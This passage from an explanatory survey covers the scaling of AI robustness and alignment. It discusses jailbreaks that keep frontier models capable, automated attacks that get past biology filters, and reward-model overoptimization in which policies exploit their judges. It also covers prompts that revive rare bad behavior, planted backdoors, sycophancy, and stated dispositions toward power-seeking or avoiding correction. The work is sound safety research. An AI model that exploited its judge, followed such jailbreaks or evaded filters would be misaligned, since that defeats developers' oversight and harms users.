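A model can improve against one kind of attack without improving against other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 shows that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported test of prompt injection. But in coding and computer-use tests without the production filters, it refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate and borderline security work, so Anthropic may simply have made it more willing to help in general. In tests with several turns, it handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus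 5 did, but those about surveillance and influence operations worse.

### What an attacker gets from a successful attack

An attack success rate counts every failure equally, but a more capable model's failures can do more harm. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Earlier research had found that complicated jailbreaks make the model worse at the task, a loss called the *jailbreak tax*. Developers could therefore hope that an attacker who got past the safeguards would receive poor answers.

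Zhu, Wang and other Anthropic researchers found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) that this tax shrinks as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured how well the models then answered multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Many of the jailbreaks came from outside testers whom Anthropic pays to find weaknesses, or from experts at the British and American government AI safety institutes. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

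When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Even under attack, Opus 4.6 beat an unattacked Sonnet 4.5 on all five question sets. This is partly because a weaker model often can't understand a complicated jailbreak, whereas a stronger one can follow it and still answer the question. Greater capability therefore helps the attacker here, as it did in one of Zaremba and colleagues' tests of o1-mini.

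A simple calculation shows what this does to the safety margin a developer needs. Let $q$ be the chance that an attack succeeds, $r$ the share of the model's capability that survives it, and $V$ the harm that someone could do with the full capability. The expected harm from one attack is then roughly

$$q\,r\,V .$$

Going from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raises $r$ from 0.67 to 0.92. If $V$ stays the same, the developer has to reduce $q$ by about 28% to keep the expected harm constant. If the stronger model also doubles $V$, the required reduction is 64%. Risk can therefore increase from one model to the next even when the attack success rate falls.

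The questions test knowledge and reasoning, which are only part of what a person would need to cause serious harm. Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on questions that need several steps of reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, they reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced safety training by about 40%. This loss of performance may therefore still offer some protection on long tasks, though the main results suggest that it will shrink there too.

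Zhu and colleagues also tested the strongest automated attack they knew of against Anthropic's filters for biology. On three models, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts past the filter while reducing the models' performance by less than 5%. Versions of the attack that evaded the filter more successfully did not reduce performance more than the others. The sample is small, but an attack that gets at least 23 of 25 prompts through has clearly defeated the filter. The browser filters had stopped most attempts in Anthropic's own test, so a filter's robustness depends on the attack at least as much as a model's does. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on attacks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

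### Releases that depend on filters

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two forms, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model. They differ only in their filters. Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. The company evidently does not consider the model's training sufficient protection for general release in these two fields.

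Filters have their own trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because a filter set to block anything that looks slightly suspicious also blocks harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and accepted that its filters would block some legitimate work. These filters still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, so they had also improved. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1.

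Three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out several steps to slow the company's own development. One was to pause the general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve. Amodei writes that these filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

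A filter that was good enough for one model can be inadequate for the next, even if it works just as well, because a failure would do more harm. This is the effect of a larger $V$ in the calculation above. If scale reliably made models robust, we would expect a company to rely less on filters as its models grew. Anthropic is relying on them more, although this reflects the company's judgment about risk, not a measurement of robustness.

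### Failures without an attacker

Frontier models also still make mistakes that nobody has tried to cause. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and across the variants. The best of them scored 92.4% on this stricter measure, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

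Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who wants to automate a task, because an error anywhere in the sequence can spoil the result.

The stricter score resembles robust accuracy with a very small perturbation set, since it covers only a few variants that the researchers wrote in advance rather than all allowed alterations. An adversary who could search for more variants would presumably find more failures, so the best models' 14% failure rate is probably a lower limit on their fragility on these tasks.

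Kelly and colleagues built each group of questions around one that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred failures that would look absurd to people. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions, so results on it don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. But nobody tailored the questions to the best models, which still failed some of them.

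Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, which fits McDonald and colleagues' findings on altered images.

### A comparison that would isolate scale

When successive models take the same test, as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 did with Gray Swan, falling attack success rates are good evidence that users have become safer from the kinds of attack in that test. They don't show whether scale is the cause, because more parameters, better examples of prompt injection in training, or a general improvement in following the right instructions could each have produced the same results.

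To separate the effect of scale from the effect of training against attacks, a laboratory would have to train a series of models that differ only in size and make two versions of each. Both versions would learn to follow instructions, but only one would also train on a fixed set of attacks, the same for every size. Testers would then attack every version with no filters in place, developing new attacks for each one and giving every attacker the same amount of compute.

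Comparing the first versions across sizes would measure the effect of size without adversarial training. Comparing the two versions at each size would show how much adversarial training adds, and whether larger models learn more from it. Adding identical filters to all the models afterwards would measure the filters' contribution. A second series of models, with a fixed size and increasing amounts of data, would be needed to separate the effect of data from that of parameters.

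Howe and colleagues came close to this design with their size comparisons, but on much smaller models. Only the laboratories can use it on frontier models. They could start with less expensive evidence by publishing results measured without filters for the small, medium and large models of one generation, along with how much training against attacks each received. They could also report how much capability each model keeps after a successful attack, because a larger model that fails half as often may still be more dangerous.

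## What the results imply for robust alignment

Most of the attackers discussed so far have been people or programs outside the system they attack. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, can also create an attacker inside the training process.

People can't check every output of a model in training, so developers often train a second model to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then adjusts the main model, called the *policy*, so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that such methods depend on a robust judge:

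1. The judge is itself a learned model, and by 2023 no learned model with a non-trivial task was known to have withstood a well-resourced attack.
2. Training searches for outputs that the judge scores highly.
3. If the judge gives some bad outputs high scores, this search tends to find them, as an attacker would.
4. The policy can then satisfy the judge without behaving as intended.

The argument holds even if the policy has no intent to deceive its judge. Gradient descent alone can produce a policy that fools the judge, since very simple search algorithms can fool much larger networks.

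The essay gives subjective ratings of several alignment methods, based on how easily the main system could exploit the helper model and how strongly training pushes it to do so.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and other training on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
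| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated amplification of an imitation-trained model | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is fairly safe because the model is trained only to match examples, so exploiting a judge's mistakes doesn't help it do better in training, but its performance stops at roughly the human level. An audit after training is also fairly safe, but less so if the developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes.

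### Over-optimization of reward models

The third and fourth steps are measurable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model. The gold model's score rose to a peak and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

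They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $K$, which describes how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The simplest method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the judge prefers, which gives $K=\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d=\sqrt K$, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the judge's errors cancel it. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If a better judge halves $\beta$ and leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, the peak is twice as high and the divergence there is four times as large. If that divergence rises from $K=2$ to $K=8$, for instance, a developer could choose among about 8,100 answers instead of 19 before quality starts to fall. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $d(\alpha-\beta\log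 d)$, which also rises and then falls.

Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, and the improvement was roughly logarithmic in the number of parameters. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a smooth gain in robustness. It is evidence that scale alone improves robustness, because nobody had trained these judges against an adversary.

Random errors in the judge can't explain why quality eventually falls. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed with equal variance. On average, quality then rises half as much as the score, but it keeps rising. For quality to fall, the judge must have learned something that works on ordinary answers and fails on unusual ones. For example, if longer answers are usually better, the judge may learn to reward length, and the policy then learns to pad its answers. Length is then like the weak features in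 the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which help on ordinary inputs but are easy to manipulate.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the rise and fall in quality as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

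### When the policy grows too

A larger judge may not help if a larger policy is better at finding the judge's mistakes. Gao and colleagues saw no sign of this when they compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which peaked at almost the same divergence. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate a judge.

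In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested more sizes, training policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion. They measured the results with a 32-billion-parameter gold model trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For judges that answered immediately, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points, which normally corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons.

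Policy size mattered more than it had in 2022. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 of training and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130, though the larger policy reached a higher peak. The larger policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment can't confirm that this is why it declined.

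A judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how good a policy it would produce in training. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately, yet the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. This resembles the gap between standard and robust error, because optimization moves the policy's stories away from those in the test.

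All these rankings depend on the gold model, a learned judge with its own weaknesses. In one setting, when the policy's gold rating was highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the policies from the two kinds of judge, the immediate judges' policies won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm their advantage.

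### How much optimization the data can support

More preference data also make a judge safer to optimize against, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit for a simplified model. The true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no method can improve average quality by more than

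$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The logarithm arises because the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The possible gain is therefore limited to $3.7\sigma$ with a thousand relevant responses and $5.3\sigma$ with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by 41%. A developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons to use each additional unit of $K$ productively.

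In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew about as slowly as the theorem predicts. For the smallest judge, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the slow growth.

The theorem assumes a judge can reuse comparisons across prompts but can't learn anything about responses missing from the data. The judges in the experiments scored new answers to new prompts, so they must have generalized. The good fit therefore doesn't show that the theorem gives the right reason for the slow growth.

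### Which theorems carry over to judges

The theorems on robust learning don't apply directly to a judge used to train a policy. They assume a known perturbation set and a label that stays correct after the perturbation, but a policy can output any text, and changing an answer often changes how good it is. An attack on an image classifier searches only for errors, while training a policy to score highly also finds answers that really are better, which is why quality rises before it falls.

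The closest equivalent to a perturbation set is a limit on divergence from the original policy, but this limit is loose. If the original policy gives some answer with probability $q$, a policy that always gives this answer has a divergence of $\log(1/q)$. A limit of $K=10$ therefore allows a policy to always give an answer that originally had about a 1 in 22,000 chance. The positive results on sample size, such as that of Hanneke and Shaeiri, would help only if the judge's training covered every answer the policy might find within this limit.

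Theorems about fragile features seem to apply best to alignment, since they require only a feature that predicts quality on ordinary answers and is easy to fake. The law of robustness is probably less relevant, because a judge that sees each comparison once, like those of Aouad and colleagues, has little chance to memorize noisy preferences. The theorems on gradient training suggest that a judge could remain fragile at any size, but they cover only two-layer networks.

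### Behaviors that training makes rare

Some theorems concern the finished policy. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a bad behavior rare without removing it, a long enough prompt can bring it back.

They describe the model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text $P_+$ and a badly behaved source $P_-$:

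$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+ ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the small initial weight of the bad source. A prompt changes the weights, because text that $P_-$ is more likely to produce is evidence for $P_-$. The main assumption is that the two sources stay distinguishable. However much text $P_-$ has already written, its next sentence must favour $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than some amount $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. After $n$ such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad source are typically at least about

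$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}.$$

For any positive $\alpha$, the bad source dominates once $n$ is large enough, and the model then continues the text as $P_-$ would. With $\beta=1$, reaching even odds takes about 14 sentences if $\alpha$ is one in a million and about 28 if it is one in a trillion. Making the behavior a million times rarer only doubles the prompt length here, and either prompt would easily fit in a real model's context window.

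Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for a model with a protective opening prompt and for a system that picks the best-behaved of several answers. In tests on LLaMA models, they found preliminary signs that RLHF makes bad behavior easier to distinguish, which would increase $\beta$ and shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

The bound requires $P_-$ and $P_+$ to stay distinguishable, in addition to a bad output having nonzero probability, which is true of almost every possible output of a language model. Training could undermine the distinguishability assumption. A well-behaved assistant can predict that users will write harmful text and still refuse to continue it. If $P_+$ predicts such text from users about as well as $P_-$ does, the text is hardly evidence for either source, and a longer prompt helps the attacker little. Model size doesn't appear in the bound, so scale would have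 to help by changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$, but a larger model that is better at picking up cues from its context could well have a larger $\beta$.

### Claims that robust alignment is impossible

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a much broader claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. The paper extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI and concludes that every set of guardrails will let some harmful prompts through.

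The conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. A guardrail has to decide whether a prompt breaks a policy, but the proof shows that we can't prove every algorithm that outputs the prompt is longer than some number $n$. This concerns how far the prompt can be compressed, which guardrails don't need to establish. For example, a one-line program can perfectly enforce a policy that forbids every prompt containing the letter q, even though infinitely many prompts break it, as the proof requires. Real policies are much harder to enforce because harm is hard to define and recognize, which is a different problem from incompleteness. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing attacks, and recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

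Rice's theorem, from 1953, is a sounder basis for claims of undecidability. It implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever produces a harmful output. But developers only need to check their own system, and they can choose one whose behavior they can verify or add a simple component that limits what it can do. A model with a finite context window also has only finitely many possible prompts, so in principle the question is decidable for that model. With 50,000 different tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470{,}000}$ prompts, which is too many to check one by one, but a proof could cover many of them at once.

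Arguments from computational complexity also concern worst cases that may differ from the systems people build. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some specially constructed models have harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. Such theorems rule out a universal guarantee. Whether they limit a particular system depends on whether it meets their assumptions and how much effort an attack on it would take. By that standard, Wolf and colleagues' bound is the most worrying of these results, because the prompts it predicts are short.

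### How the cost of correction grows

A practical alternative to asking whether alignment is possible is to measure how its cost changes with model size. Canale calls the effort needed to hold one kind of failure below a fixed target the *alignment burden*, and models it as

$$B(N)=aN^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the size of the model and $\alpha$ is now an exponent. If the budget for safety grows in proportion to $N$, an exponent below 1 means that the burden takes up a shrinking share of the budget, and an exponent above 1 means that it eventually exceeds the budget.

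Canale used public data from Howe and colleagues to estimate how the compute needed for adversarial robustness grows with model size. Across eight Pythia spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed to reduce a gradient attack's success rate to 10% grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78.

This explains how defending a larger model can take more compute but a smaller share of its pretraining compute. The largest model had about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, and by the fitted formula it needed about 33 times as much compute to defend. Pretraining compute also grew 340-fold, so the compute needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. On three other tasks, the fitted exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49.

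The estimated exponent may be too low. To keep total compute similar across model sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five, with attacks that grew stronger more slowly for the small models. This may have inflated the compute figures for the small models. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but the interval for the exponent estimated from them, −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether there was a bias. The researchers also used the same attack for every model size, although real attackers' budgets may grow.

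In a second study, Canale measured the compute needed to correct three other failures in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters: choosing false answers to questions (*truthfulness*), choosing answers that favour, for example, seeking power or avoiding correction (*stated dispositions*), and matching answers to the user's stated views (*sycophancy*). Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden phrase that triggers a hostile reply, in models with up to 14 billion parameters and tried to remove it. The table gives wider intervals than the one above because they allow for several comparisons at once.

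| Failure to correct | Exponent | Interval | Compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 10 times |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | – | – |

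Correcting false answers and dispositions clearly took relatively less effort as models grew, and both results held in a second model family. The evidence for the same trend in sycophancy is inconclusive, even after extra runs at 72 billion parameters lowered the exponent to 0.83. Before correction, sycophancy rose from 61% to 96% with model size, so a failure can become more common in larger models without becoming much harder to correct.

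Two details make the favourable exponents less reassuring. First, larger models started closer to the target because they initially gave fewer false answers. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own initial rate of false answers, the exponent for truthfulness rose to 0.57, from 0.09 under comparable rules. Second, the exponents were higher among the larger models. The exponent for dispositions was 0.71 among models with at least 3 billion parameters, and a curved fit gave a slope of 0.99 at 72 billion, close to the point where the relative cost stops falling.

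Canale proves that this kind of curve is expected if the total burden is a sum of power laws. Suppose two failures are equally burdensome to correct in a small model, but the burden grows with model size with an exponent of 0.5 for the first and 1.2 for the second. In a model a thousand times larger, the first burden is about 32 times as large and the second about 4,000 times as large, so nearly all of the growth in the total comes from the second. A fit to small models would therefore underestimate the burden for large ones, and a low average exponent is little reassurance if one important failure has a high exponent.

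Only the spam classifier experiments included a search for inputs on which the correction fails. The models chose between two prepared answers, so the exponents describe the resources needed for ordinary correction, not for correction that withstands such a search.

### How far corrections generalize

Alignment training can be practical only if it changes behavior beyond the training examples. In Canale's experiments, some corrections carried over to other failures. Training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy hardly affected either rate.

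Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor when its examples don't include the trigger. When half the safety examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When none did, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the two largest. Canale had placed the backdoor in a component that the safety training could counteract but not edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

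Adversarial training generalized unevenly too. Howe and colleagues trained some classifiers only against random strings, and none of these, at any size, reached Canale's 10% target against the gradient attack. The defended Go programs also lost to new variants of the ring attack.

### The case for optimism

Alignment may not require near-zero robust error. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* would count the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller failures remained. For example, a self-driving car's judge might give 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs, and −10 for crashing. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but not to make crashing score well. Robust error would count the wasted trip and a crash equally. Even by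 this lenient standard, the essay gave only a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be.

Developers can also retrain the judge as the policy changes, using the outputs it overrated. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new judge for each, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final quality. Going from one round to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred, so the returns diminish but don't stop within the range where the formula holds. Retraining works only if the people who supply the new labels can recognize the bad outputs. The FAR.AI essay suggests also resetting the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each update of the judge, so that the judge only has to avoid repeated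 failures against the same attack rather than withstand every new attack at once.

Another option is to let the judge abstain when an output is too unfamiliar and pass the case to a person or a slower check. Gao and colleagues believe that most of the drop in quality comes from unusual outputs. If so, abstaining could prevent much of that drop. A deployed system could also abstain, by refusing or asking for help. The classifier built by Garg and colleagues abstains when an input doesn't match its signature.

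Abstention works only if the system can tell which inputs are unfamiliar, and models often fail to detect that adversarial inputs are. For example, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed high through most of the ring attack. A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs would be another learned model that an attacker could try to fool. Keeping the policy close to its starting point is a cruder way to avoid unfamiliar outputs, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalizing divergence from that starting point worked no better than stopping training early.

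Developers control what this internal adversary's search optimizes and how long it runs, an advantage they lack against outside attackers. They can keep a detector's outputs out of the training signal, so that training does not directly reward defeating it. They can also run very different kinds of checks, such as adversarial tests and tools that inspect the model's weights, and investigate when any one of them flags a problem. This protection weakens each time developers use what the checks flag to decide how to train the next version.
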